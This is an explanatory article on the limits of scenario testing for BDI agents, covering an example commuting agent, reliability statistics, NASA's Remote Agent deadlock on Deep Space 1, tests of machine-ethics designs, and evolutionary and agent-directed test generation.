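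The argument works only if plan selection is fixed. If the platform picks among the applicable plans at random, a pass shows that the agent can make the right choice, but not that it will do so next time. The agent must also have no hidden state, meaning data that affects its behaviour but isn't part of its beliefs, events or intentions. Winikoff and Cranefield point out that a plan body can often contain arbitrary code. A counter in that code, or a change in the order in which parts of the program run, can make two apparently identical runs differ. The agent's perception has to be correct too, or the same weather may produce different beliefs on different evenings.

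Even then, the agent will make the same choice, but that choice may not suit the new situation. The agent can hold the same beliefs when cycling home is sensible and when it is impossible.

Testers also cannot assume that the agent will behave correctly in a situation between two tested ones. Engineers can often reason this way about physical structures, since a bridge that holds 10 and 30 tonnes will also hold 20. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this reasoning does not work for software, which fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than when a measurable stress becomes too great. Suppose the go-home agent counts a train as imminent if it leaves between 0 and 15 minutes from now, and calculates the wait by subtracting the current clock time from the departure time. It could pass storyboards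 at noon, 17:01 and 23:00. At 23:58, with a train at 00:06, the subtraction gives minus 1,432 minutes, and the agent concludes that no train is imminent.

### Five kinds of unforeseen situation

The events in a storyboard can occur in an order it doesn't cover. In the delayed-train storyboard, the agent learns of the delay at the station. On another evening, the railway might announce the delay at 16:55, before the agent has the goal of going home. If the agent uses only the timetable to decide whether a train is imminent, it will still set out at 17:01 for the 17:12 train. The check at the station will then fail because of a delay that the agent perceived before it left.

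The agent can also have a false belief. If its rain sensor is under a porch roof, it will believe that a wet evening is dry and choose the bicycle, as it did in a dry-weather storyboard. Because equal beliefs lead to equal choices, the agent repeats a tested decision in a situation where that decision is wrong. A storyboard that inserts the belief directly cannot reveal this problem, because it bypasses the sensor.

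Sometimes no plan applies, as when a bus strike coincides with steady rain and no train. Testers can easily notice this because the interpreter reports that the goal has failed. Designers can prevent the failure by adding a plan that always applies, but the agent may then use that plan where it makes no sense. Plan C already has this problem, since at three in the morning the agent will walk to the bus stop before it checks whether any buses are running.

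A plan can be applicable even though its context condition omits something that matters, as the bicycle plan's does. Nothing in the agent or the interpreter then signals a problem, because the plan meets every condition the designers wrote.

Finally, the world can break an assumption built into the script. In a simple scripted environment, catching the bus either succeeds or fails, but a real bus may stop halfway and leave its passengers at the roadside. The agent did catch the bus, so it goes on to the next step of Plan C and starts walking home from several kilometres away. A new storyboard can easily reorder events or remove every applicable plan, but it cannot include a bus journey that ends halfway until someone changes the environment.

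### The bicycle at the office

Suppose the team has written three storyboards that together use all three plans, and the agent passes them all. On an evening that none of them covers, the train is late, as in the third storyboard, but the rain stops at 17:06 while the agent is walking to the station.

| Evening | Rain | Train | Plans the agent chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First storyboard | Throughout | On time | A at the office | Home by train |
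| Second storyboard | None | None imminent | B at the office | Home by bicycle |
| Third storyboard | Throughout | Late | A at the office, then C at the station | Home by bus |
| Not written down | Stops at 17:06 | Late | A at the office, then B at the station | The bicycle is still at the office |

The agent's reasoning on the last evening runs as follows:

```
17:01  raining, train imminent        applicable: A, C    choose A
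17:06  the rain stops                 belief about rain updated
17:10  punctuality check fails        tried: A
17:10  not raining, has a bicycle     applicable: B, C    choose B
17:10  start cycle_home               bicycle is eight minutes' walk away
```

Every part of the program works as written. The agent detects that the rain has stopped, the interpreter rechecks the context conditions, and Plan B's condition is true. The only fault is the ambiguous condition "has a bicycle", which is true even when the bicycle is out of reach. At every choice in the three storyboards, either the bicycle was within reach or the rain ruled out Plan B, so the agent would have passed whether the condition was correct or faulty.

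If `cycle_home` fails at once, the agent moves on to Plan C and takes the bus, so a test of the outcome passes. If the action waits for someone to unlock the bicycle, the agent may stand at the station indefinitely. If the buses are also on strike that evening, the agent could walk back to the office and cycle from there, but the interpreter will not choose Plan B again because the agent has already tried it for this goal.

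The 56 tests of the agent's choices would probably not reveal the fault. In one of them, the weather is dry, the agent has a bicycle and has already tried Plan A, and the tester has to write down the correct choice. The description does not include the agent's location, so cycling home looks right. Even tests that covered every branch would expose the fault only if the environment tracked the bicycle's location.

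The designers could repair the plan by requiring the agent and the bicycle to be in the same place:

```
+!go_home : not raining & at(Place) & bicycle_at(Place) <- cycle_home.
```

They would also need to write and test code that keeps both locations up to date. The new condition still leaves out flat tyres, ice on the road and parcels too large to carry on a bicycle. Artificial intelligence researchers use the term "qualification problem" for the fact that designers cannot realistically list every condition an action needs to work in the real world. Designers have to judge which omissions matter, and they can only do so for the ones they think of.

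### Why plans and tests share the same gaps

A designer who pictures the agent riding home from the office on a dry afternoon will probably write both the context condition and the storyboard to fit that picture, so the agent starts next to its bicycle. The storyboard's expected decisions are in effect a second version of the program, worked out by hand for one case. The test misses a fault whenever both versions are wrong in the same way.

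Researchers have studied how often this happens with separately written programs. Some engineers hoped to build very reliable systems by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each output. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes the best-known test of this idea, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of the inputs on average. If they had failed independently, two average versions would have failed together on about one input in two million. Joint failures were so much more common that Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

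Teams can make similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even versions developed independently tend to fail together if some inputs are harder than others. For example, suppose a plan's designer and a test's author, neither of whom has seen the other's work, each overlook a problem on 0.1% of ordinary evenings, but on half of the evenings when a plan has to start somewhere unexpected. If 1% of evenings are of this difficult kind, each person overlooks a problem on about 0.6% of evenings. Multiplying the two rates suggests that both will do so on about 0.004% of evenings, but the correct figure is 0.25%, about 70 times as high.

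Independent authors are still worth having. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, using several versions improved reliability, though by much less than if the versions had failed independently. An outsider may ask what "has a bicycle" means, or understand it differently and write a storyboard that the agent fails. But if the specification only requires the agent to cycle home in dry weather, the outsider and the designers both start without a requirement for wet weather. Outsiders also need to see the agent's plans to know which retries are possible, but studying them closely may lead them to share the designers' assumptions.

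Domain experts can contribute facts that programmers lack. A bus driver knows that some services stop short of their destination, and a regular cyclist knows about ice. Experts are less likely to foresee mistakes that only a program would make. No commuter standing at a station would try to ride a bicycle parked eight minutes away, so an expert probably wouldn't think to forbid it.

### What a random sample would support

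A team can learn something about situations it has not thought of by choosing tests at random. This requires an operational profile, which describes how often different situations occur in real use. For the go-home agent, the team could record the weather, trains and buses every evening for a year, then test the agent on evenings drawn at random from that record.

Let *p* be the share of evenings on which the agent would behave incorrectly. In the model Butler and Finelli use, the chance of at least one failure in *n* tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they do all pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

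```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
  ≈ 3/n                 because ln(0.05) is about −3
```

| Random scenarios, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also warns that the drug may still cause that effect.

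The upper bound is a cautious limit rather than a best guess. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it with the test results. They give a formula for an observer who starts with no knowledge of the success rate. After *n* successes in *n* independent trials, the expected chance of success is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 30 passes, this observer would expect the agent to fail on the next random evening with a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%. They also consider a program that runs continuously. For an equally ignorant observer, after a period *t₀* without a failure, the chance of a further period *t* without one is

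```
t₀ / (t₀ + t)
```

If the two periods are equal, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for a month without failing has only an even chance of running for another month without failing.

These calculations assume that the evenings are independent and that the oracle recognises every wrong decision. Wet weather tends to persist and a strike can last a week, so 30 consecutive evenings in November provide less evidence than 30 evenings chosen at random. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability depends on the environment, so the result for one town may not hold in another. A correction can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to be confident that it has not except to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure.

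The bound also applies to the average failure rate over all evenings, so an agent with a failure rate below 1% could still fail every time there is a bus strike, if strikes are rare enough.

No such bound follows from hand-picked storyboards, however many the agent passes, because they are not a random sample. Suppose that on 2% of evenings the train is late and the rain then stops, and that the agent always mishandles this combination. A random sample of 30 evenings would have a 55% chance of missing it, and it would take 149 evenings to bring that chance below 5%. One storyboard is enough to find the fault if its author thinks of the combination, but otherwise even a thousand could miss it. Hand-picking can therefore find a suspected fault much faster than random sampling, but it cannot provide a failure rate.

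A team may know that its tests have the wrong proportions, for example because half of them involve late trains when only a tenth of real evenings do. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo) offers a way to estimate the bound when the test profile differs from the profile in use. But a team cannot correct the proportions for a kind of situation it has never listed.

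Random testing also becomes impractical when the consequences of failure are severe, because a bound ten times lower requires ten times as many passes. Butler and Finelli consider a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. One copy that just met this requirement would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years. Ordinary software also contains very rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only about once every 5,000 years of execution.

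### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA let a program called the Remote Agent control the spacecraft Deep Space 1. The program had been through extensive scenario tests, but it stopped partway through its first run because of a fault that none of them had revealed. It had a planner that built new plans on board, an executive that carried them out and a third component that diagnosed faults. It was not a BDI agent, because it did not choose its plans from a library, but its executive resembled a BDI interpreter in that it could try another method when a task failed.

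The Remote Agent's developers began with two hand-built scenarios, one lasting 12 hours and the other six days. They then varied the goals, the timing of faults and the responses of the spacecraft's other software. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports roughly 200 variations for the planner, hundreds of likely failures for the diagnostic component and 20 further scenarios for the whole system. One of the most realistic testbeds could run only ten tests in four weeks, so most tests ran on simpler simulators. According to Nayak and colleagues, the team found and fixed over 800 bugs in six months, but a later NASA paper gives 100 to 200 over 18 months. By either count, the scenarios were effective at finding faults.

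The formal tests nevertheless missed some serious problems with the planner, which the team discovered by other means in early 1999. In most of these cases, the planner worked correctly but could not find a plan within its time limit. The tests had assumed that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. New restrictions from mission managers had also led the team to replace the six-day scenario with a two-day one, which removed the spare time between activities.

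One problem required a particular combination of three quantities: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation period and the length of a turn. The test generator ensured only that every pair of parameter values occurred together in at least one test, so its tests could miss this problem.

The team then used its knowledge of the planner to identify 25 moments at which a change in the starting time would alter the plan's structure. It ran 88 tests at, near and between those moments and found two more bugs. The results also showed that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible starting times, so the team prepared a procedure for that case.

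The flight began on 17 May. About 20 hours later, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine as planned. Two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) in the executive were waiting for each other, a condition known as deadlock. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain how this could happen:

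1. The first thread checks whether a new event has arrived. None has, so it decides to wait for one.
2. Before it begins to wait, the second thread sends an event.
3. The first thread begins to wait, having missed that event.
4. The second thread waits for an event from the first, which will send one only after it wakes up.

The programmers should have prevented any interruption between the check and the wait. In JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), the NASA computer scientist Nicola Muscettola said the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without encountering this bug. Havelund and colleagues report that it did not appear in over 300 hours of system-level tests.

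The two figures suggest very different levels of risk. After 3,000 successful runs, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for separate trials gives about a 1 in 3,000 chance that the next run will fail. After 300 hours without a failure, their formula for continuous running gives a 6% chance of failure in the next 20 hours. Hours are probably the fairer measure, because threads have more chances to deadlock in a longer run. An early failure in flight was therefore less surprising than the number of ground runs suggests.

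Both calculations also assume that the ground tests represented the flight. Havelund and colleagues explain that the order in which threads run depends heavily on the operating environment, including the other tasks on the computer, and that testers could not control this order. It was hidden state, so a scenario could pass on the ground and fail in space with the same goals and events. A storyboard that checked only the agent's choices would have had the same weakness. A BDI interpreter with several threads could contain the same error, but the planner's difficulties would not arise in the same form in an agent that only uses plans from a library.

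NASA researchers had found an error with the same pattern in 1997, when they used a model checker on another part of the executive. After that study ended, programmers wrote the code that deadlocked in flight.

The team quickly wrote a fix, but the mission's managers did not send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough. On 21 May, the Remote Agent ran a new six-hour scenario with the fault still in place. The team considered another deadlock very unlikely based on its ground tests, which had failed to reveal the first one, but it prepared a procedure in case the problem recurred.

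The earlier problem did not recur, but another unexpected one arose. Some supporting software failed to confirm that the ion engine had changed state, so the Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up sequence. The agent's record of the spacecraft's condition no longer matched the actual condition, but the mismatch was harmless, and the experiment met all its objectives.

### Agents without a plan library

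Someone testing a BDI agent can read its plan library to find out what it might try. Agents built on large language models, which choose their steps and software tools as they go, have no equivalent list. Two reviews argue that such agents strain the assumption that testers can specify the relevant situations in advance. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) surveys 262 papers and describes five mismatches between these agents and classical testing. One is that a requirement such as "escalate appropriately" depends on context, so testers cannot fully express it as inputs and correct outputs. Another is that the agents depend on outside services, changing data and people's responses, which a fixed test environment cannot adequately represent. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews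 240 testing practices. It concludes that established methods require clear enough limits on behaviour for a sample to represent the whole, though not a list of every possible behaviour. Agents weaken this condition when they select their own sources and tools or carry memories from one session to the next. The review excludes narrow rule-based systems, so its conclusion does not extend to the go-home agent. For language-model agents, Richard and colleagues think testers may still be able to support narrower claims, such as those about a clearly limited set of missions, if the necessary methods mature.

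## What do a few scenarios show about an agent meant to act ethically?

If the go-home agent takes the bus when its designers wanted it to take the train, they can agree that it chose wrongly. Some BDI agents face decisions that people disagree about, such as whether a smart home should tell parents that their teenager has been smoking. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how to automate moral reasoning, often build such agents by writing right and wrong explicitly into the program, for example as numerical utilities, ranked principles, or rules about what the agent must and must not do. A storyboard for one of these agents still needs an expected decision, so its author has to take a moral position first.

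### Three principles, three answers

*Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) describes a smart home just before Christmas. A mother has not wrapped her presents, and a video game would keep her child quiet, but in the example playing it is bad for the child. The home can turn on the game, turn it on and remind the mother about the presents, or do nothing. Each of three ethical principles leads to a different choice.

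| Principle | What it requires | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No alternative has a higher total utility | Turn on the game | The mother will watch her favourite show, which has a higher utility than wrapping |
| Kantian | The action uses nobody merely as a means | Turn on the game and remind the mother | The child benefits from the presents |
| Double effect | The good outweighs the bad, and the bad is neither intended nor a means to the good | Do nothing | Both alternatives use something bad for the child to achieve something good |

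If a storyboard's expected decision were "do nothing", a utilitarian agent would fail even if it worked as designed. A pass therefore shows that the agent conforms to the principle its tester chose. A pass also depends on the utilities assigned, because if wrapping had a higher utility than television, the utilitarian choice would be to remind the mother.

One response is to ask the people affected to approve the agent's rules or utilities in advance. In her slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis suggests then checking that the program always picks the least bad option according to its own theory, and that it respects overriding safety concerns and legal constraints. She also suggests "scenario probing", or checking that the agent makes the "correct" choice in specific cases. Scenario probing works best where hardly anyone disputes the answer, as with evacuating a burning house.

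### Four designs and their demonstrations

An ethical governor is a component that vetoes or selects actions on ethical grounds for the rest of a system. Ronald Arkin designed an early one that checked an autonomous weapon's proposed targets against the laws of war. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) proposed an arbiter that draws on several "evidential reasoners", and a later general-purpose governor written in Jason implements this idea.

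In three other designs, the researchers chose the situations themselves. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues added an ethical layer to a robot's control system (*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*). Alves, Dennis and Fisher designed an agent that advises a self-driving car (*An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*). Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo modelled characters who weigh their desires against their moral values (*Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation*).

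| Design | Situations | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Jason governor, remote inspection | One simulated area, with a 200-step run for each setting of the weights | Counts of warnings, radiation exposure and annoyance |
| Jason governor, smart home | One reported configuration, in a scenario adapted from earlier work | Each reasoner's recommendation and the final action |
| Robot ethical layer | Five, each reported through one representative trial | The robot's path and log, against a ranked set of laws |
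| Road-traffic agent | Two, worked out on paper | Nothing run |
| Value-sensitive agent | One choice and ten examples of emotions, on paper | Nothing run |

These papers use few scenarios partly because they introduce mechanisms, which a short example can explain quickly. Bremner and colleagues describe earlier work in the field as largely theoretical, and the few implementations as mostly initial proofs of principle. For each new scenario, someone also has to write down the possible actions, their consequences and an answer that readers will accept.

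Most of the researchers make correspondingly modest claims. The governor's developers offer it as a basis for further experiments. Alves and colleagues leave implementation to future work, as do Battaglino and colleagues. Bremner and colleagues say they believe theirs is the first formally verified ethical robot, but a footnote limits this claim to "a simple laboratory test scenario".

### A governor that weighs safety against autonomy

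The Jason governor consists of several agents. An execution agent requests a suggested action from each evidential reasoner. Each reasoner represents one concern, such as safety or privacy. The arbiter selects from the suggestions, and the execution agent carries out the selection.

In the remote-inspection scenario, a robot accompanies a simulated human through a grid with radioactive cells. The safety reasoner suggests approaching or warning the human when there is danger. The autonomy reasoner suggests keeping a distance, especially if the human is "annoyed" because the robot has been close for at least four consecutive steps.

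Suppose the human is near a highly radioactive cell and still annoyed, but the robot is no longer close. The safety reasoner suggests approaching and the autonomy reasoner suggests staying put, each with a utility of 3. In the published settings, the arbiter multiplies safety utilities by 1.2, so approaching wins by 3.6 to 3. With equal weights, the two suggestions would tie, and the arbiter would keep whichever it had considered first.

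When the developers gave autonomy more weight, the human stepped on radioactive cells more often. Giving safety more weight annoyed the human more often but did not reduce exposure, because the warnings already had high utilities. The experiment has no pass mark. It shows what developers would give up by changing the weights, and they decide which trade-off to accept.

### The teenager and the smoke detector

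In the smart-home scenario, the air-conditioning system detects tobacco smoke in a teenager's room. Four reasoners each rate one possible action "yes", "no" or "maybe". A reasoner answers "maybe" if neither its condition for "yes" nor its condition for "no" holds.

| Reasoner, by rank | Action | "Yes" if | "No" if | Reported configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety | Warn the parents | They are at home | They are out and minors may legally smoke | No |
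| 2. Legal | Warn the authorities | Smoking is illegal for minors, this is a repeat and the parents are out | Smoking is legal | No |
| 3. Privacy | Warn the teenager | This is the first time | This is a repeat and the parents are at home | Yes |
| 4. Reliability | Log the incident | Logging is on and there is enough smoke | Logging is off | Maybe |

The run proceeds as follows:

1. The execution agent asks all four reasoners what to do.
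2. The developers have supplied none of the facts in the table, so the program treats smoking as legal, the parents as out and the incident as the first.
3. The reasoners send their ratings to the arbiter.
4. The arbiter keeps every action rated "yes". If there were none, it would take the "maybe" from the highest-ranked reasoner.
5. Warning the teenager is the only "yes", so the home does that.

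Now suppose the parents are at home and everything else stays the same. The safety reasoner now rates warning the parents "yes", and the privacy reasoner still rates warning the teenager "yes". The arbiter sends both actions to the execution agent, which carries out the first on the list. The ranks do not settle the choice, because the arbiter uses them only to choose between "maybe" ratings. The published description does not specify how the list is ordered. If the order depends on which message arrives first, the home could warn the parents on one evening and only the teenager on another, given the same facts.

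The rules depend on five true-or-false facts, which give 32 combinations. At least two reasoners answer "yes" in 13 of them, so this case is not rare.

Even a single "yes" can be contentious. The home will report the teenager to the authorities if smoking is illegal for minors, this is the second incident, the parents are out and there is only a little smoke. The privacy reasoner cannot rate the report badly, because it rates only its own action. Some families would call this a serious fault, while the designers might say that the rules worked as intended. The reported configuration treats smoking as legal, so it does not settle the question of whether this is a fault.

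### Rescuing a robot from danger

Bremner and colleagues tested their ethical layer with two small humanoid NAO robots, one standing in for a human. The other robot simulated the outcome of each available movement and compared the results using Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third. The researchers acknowledged the laws' shortcomings but chose them because they are simple and well known.

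The arena contained one safe object and one dangerous one. In the first experiment, the robot's own controller gave it the dangerous object as its goal, and it went to the safe one instead. In the second, the only change was that the "human" ordered it to go to the dangerous object, and the robot obeyed. When the "human" walked towards the danger, the robot intercepted it, whether the robot had its own goal or had been ordered to go elsewhere. In the last experiment, an added rule made the robot choose a later interception point, where it would have more time to wait.

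These experiments are better evidence than five unrelated successes would be, because changing only the source of the goal changed the robot's decision as the laws require. This suggests that the ranking caused the decision. The interceptions also worked on physical robots, even though the simulations had mispredicted some travel times.

But the tests were easier than real rescues. The "human" moved at about half the robot's speed and headed for one of the two objects, as the robot's model assumed. None of the experiments included two people in danger, and Bremner and colleagues note that Asimov's laws offer no way to choose between two people when only one can be saved. The team also used a model checker to examine all of the decision module's possible choices, but it tested them against the same laws.

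### A car at a green light and a stolen sweet

Alves and colleagues derived their agent's utilities partly from guidelines by Germany's national ethics committee for automated vehicles. Keeping other road users safe and keeping passengers safe are each worth 10, and obeying the traffic rules is worth 9. In one example, the light is green but a pedestrian is hurrying across. The agent recommends braking, by 10 to 9, even though Alves and colleagues count stopping at a green light as breaking a rule.

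The other example adds a car behind. Protecting the pedestrian and protecting the passengers now tie at 10, so the agent hands control to the human driver. The example leaves out whether the driver would have time to react. The recommendation in the first example depends on a one-point difference. If obeying the rules were worth 10, the agent would hand over control there too, even though braking would endanger nobody.

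The value-sensitive agent has a different aim. Battaglino and colleagues wanted to simulate how people reason about values, for use in virtual companions and fictional characters, rather than to build an ideal moral agent. In their example, Max wants Mary's chocolate and can either steal it or ask for it. He compares the emotions he expects from each plan:

```
utility  = (joy + pride) − (distress + self-reproach)

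stealing = chance of success × (chocolate − honesty) / effort
asking   = chance of success × chocolate / effort
```

Suppose Max values the chocolate at 0.6 and honesty at 0.9, and each plan takes one unit of effort. If stealing has a 90% chance of success and asking has a 50% chance, stealing scores −0.27 and asking scores 0.30. Max therefore asks, as he does in the story when honesty is very important to him.

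The story does not cover the case where every plan is dishonest. The formula divides self-reproach by effort, so a theft that takes twice as much effort scores −0.135 instead of −0.27. The agent always picks the highest score, so it would choose the harder theft only because it is harder. If the character steals, the model is not necessarily wrong, since a strong enough craving may overcome Max's honesty. The model should be judged by whether people would behave and feel the same way, which Battaglino and colleagues planned to test later.

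### Values that depend on the context

An encoding of someone's values that suits one setting may fail in another. Dennis gives an example called "The Smart Home that would not evacuate". Turning on the lights and leaving the house are each slightly bad, with a weight of 1, while being safe is good, with a weight of 10. Being able to see is good with a weight of 2 or 0, depending on the context. People can leave only if they can see, and the home may take an action only if its good consequences outweigh the bad.

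Suppose a fire starts at night, when the lights are off and seeing is worth 0. If the home considers one action at a time, neither of the actions it needs is permissible:

```
evacuate in the dark:  nobody can leave     total  0
turn on the lights:    −1 + 0               total −1
```

It was reasonable to give no value to seeing while everyone was asleep, but during a fire the same number keeps people inside.

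In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues propose attaching a guard formula, a logical condition, to each context-dependent part of an encoding. When the guard is true, the program updates the utilities or other values. A guard resembles a plan's context condition, but it changes how the agent evaluates actions rather than which plans it may use.

In one of their examples, a home checks every ten minutes whether to turn off a light. Turning it off gains 1 point for saving electricity and loses 10 points for poor visibility in the evening, but none at night. The home therefore leaves the light on in the evening (1 − 10 = −9) and turns it off at night (1 − 0 = 1). But if someone gets up at night to feed a baby, the "night" guard is still true, and the home will turn off the light within ten minutes. The designers can add a guard for people who are awake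 at night, as Dennis and colleagues do in a larger case study, but only once they have thought of the situation.

Guards can also conflict. To fix the evacuation problem, the designers might add a "fire" guard that makes seeing worth 2, but during a fire at night, the "night" guard would set the same value to 0. The general proposal includes no way to resolve such conflicts. The implemented version avoids them by requiring that guards that can be true together never assign different values to the same thing, so the designers would have to restrict the "night" guard to nights without a fire.

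The larger case study covers day, night, fire, noisy children, and a parent who wants to watch television or wrap presents. It showed that the Kantian principle can only rule actions out. On a quiet evening, a home using that principle alone would be as likely to evacuate its residents as to turn on the lights. The researchers therefore added utilitarian reasoning to choose among the permitted actions.

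They also proved that, for every combination and sequence of the listed contexts, an agent that believes there is a fire will eventually try to evacuate the house. The proof doesn't show that people would get out, and in Dennis's example an attempt in the dark would achieve nothing.

Dennis and colleagues do not present guard formulas as a complete solution. They ask whose ethics an encoding captures and who is left out when designers consult stakeholders. If the designers of the lighting system consulted only people who sleep at night, they might never hear from the night-shift worker whose lights keep going out.

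## What do generated tests, model checking and runtime monitoring add?

A storyboard tests only the events its author wrote down. A test generator chooses the events automatically, a model checker works through every combination of beliefs the agent could receive, and a runtime monitor checks the agent in use for events its designers had assumed would not happen. What people supply to each method still limits the faults it can find.

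### Searching for difficult scenarios

Evolutionary testing starts with a set of random scenarios. A program runs the agent in each one and gives the scenario a higher fitness score the closer the agent came to failing. The program keeps the highest-scoring scenarios, combines parts of them or changes details at random to produce new ones, and repeats the process for many generations.

Nguyen and colleagues proposed evolutionary testing for agents in 2009. A later version of their work, *Evolutionary testing of autonomous software agents*, argues that agents need a wide range of tests because their goals and knowledge can change, so they may react differently to the same input at different times. The search should also find demanding scenarios that the agent's developers would not think of. Nguyen and colleagues describe how to derive the fitness measures, and they evaluated the approach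 on two simulated agents.

A scenario for the go-home agent could consist of two numbers, the time the rain stops and the length of the train's delay. The fitness score could be the number of minutes the agent takes to get home, with a limit of 120. Suppose the environment also tracks the bicycle's location, and `cycle_home` waits until someone unlocks the bicycle.

| Rain stops | Train's delay | What the agent does | Score |
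|---|---|---|---|
| 19:00 | None | Takes the train | 30 |
| 19:00 | 20 minutes | Walks to the station, then takes the bus | 39 |
| 17:06 | 20 minutes | Walks to the station, then waits to unlock a bicycle that is at the office | 120 |

The delayed train scores higher than the punctual one, so the program keeps the delay and varies the weather. Any variation where the rain stops before 17:10 then exposes the ambiguous bicycle condition. The program can reach this case without anyone having thought of a late train followed by dry weather, but someone still had to make the rain and the delay adjustable and build an environment in which a bicycle stays where the agent left it.

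The result also depends on the fitness measure. If `cycle_home` failed at once instead of waiting, the agent would take the bus and get home in 39 minutes. The faulty decision would then score no higher than an ordinary late train, so the search would not favour it.

A high score doesn't always indicate a fault. The program would soon find the evening with no trains, no buses and steady rain, when the agent is right to fail. Someone has to separate such cases from real mistakes. *Evolutionary testing* originally used two objectives, and *Preference-Based Many-objective Evolutionary Testing Generates Harder Test Cases for Autonomous Agents* reports that a version with seven produced harder tests. Harder tests don't necessarily reveal more faults, and like hand-picked storyboards, they can't provide a failure rate.

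### BDI agents that produce tests

Random events work poorly for testing a long exchange between an agent and a person, because most random sequences break off early. A simulated person with goals and plans is more likely to complete it. *Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) uses BDI agents to produce this behaviour.

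Their case study was a humanoid robot that helps a person assemble a table. The person asks for a table leg, and the robot fetches one and holds it out. Sensors then estimate whether the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling. The robot should let go only if all three are true. The researchers used BDI agents to generate the tests, but the program they tested was the robot's control code, which was 264 statements of ordinary Python.

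The researchers modelled the control program as a BDI agent with 12 plans and the person as one with 48. The system produces a test in four steps:

1. A "meta" agent chooses a set of beliefs and sends it to the simulated person. The beliefs determine how many legs the person will request, whether the person will get bored, and what the sensors will report for each leg.
2. The BDI agents interact, and a record of what the person did becomes an outline of the test, such as "ask for a leg, wait for the signal, say you are ready, look at the leg".
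3. A program fills in details, such as durations and head positions, by choosing values from permitted ranges.
4. The real control program runs in a physics simulator while monitors check it against four written requirements.

With 38 beliefs to choose from, there were about 275 billion possible sets, most of which would not lead to a completed handover. The researchers compared three ways of choosing sets. They wrote 130 by hand, drew 100 at random from groups they had defined, and had a program learn which to use.

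The program used reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and adjusts its choices according to a numerical reward. Here the action was adding a belief to the set. The reward was 100 if the agents used as many of their plans as possible and −100 if they used too few, with small rewards for near misses. After each attempt, the program updated a score Q for choosing belief *b* after plan *p*:

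```
new Q(p, b) = (1 − α) × old Q(p, b) + α × (reward + γ × best Q available next)
```

The learning rate α sets how much one result changes the score, and γ sets the weight given to later choices. If every score starts at zero and α is 0.1, a belief that earns the full reward rises to 10. With the researchers' settings, the program would then be about 2.7 times as likely to choose that belief as one still at zero. The scores settled after about three hours.

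All three methods produced tests that reached the highest code coverage possible. A comparison set of 100 tests, generated by stringing the person's actions together at random without a BDI model, covered much less code. The three methods differed more in how often they tested particular requirements, such as that the robot must release the leg when the person is ready and must not close its hand when the person's hand is too near.

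| How the researchers chose the tests | Tests | Tests that checked the release | Failed releases | Tests in which the hand closed too near the person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief sets by hand | 138 | 91 (66%) | 1 | 12 (9%) |
| Belief sets at random | 100 | 7 (7%) | 0 | 10 (10%) |
| Belief sets by reinforcement learning | 134 | 24 (18%) | 0 | 11 (8%) |
| Random actions, no BDI model | 100 | 1 (1%) | 0 | 20 (20%) |

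Araiza-Illan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning clearly outperforms existing approaches in coverage, variety and automation. It did save them from picking the sets themselves, but the sets chosen by hand had the advantage that far more of their tests reached a release. The hand-chosen sets also produced the only release failure, in which the robot let go too slowly. That one failure is weak evidence that people choose better tests, because if about one release in 91 is too slow, 24 releases would include no slow one about 77% of the time.

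More surprisingly, the last column shows that the random actions exposed the dangerous hand movement about twice as often as the other methods, even though they almost never led to a handover. The paper does not explain this. Perhaps a person who acts at random is more likely to put a hand in the wrong place than one who follows a sensible plan. If so, tests that imitate cooperative people could miss faults that uncooperative or confused people would trigger.

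Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues applied a similar idea to automated driving in *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2019). Tests directed by agents were effective about twice as often as pseudo-random ones. A test counted as effective if it created the situation a given safety check applies to, whether or not the car passed the check. The agents therefore reduced the number of runs that never created that situation, which would count as weak failures in the bushfire study's terms.

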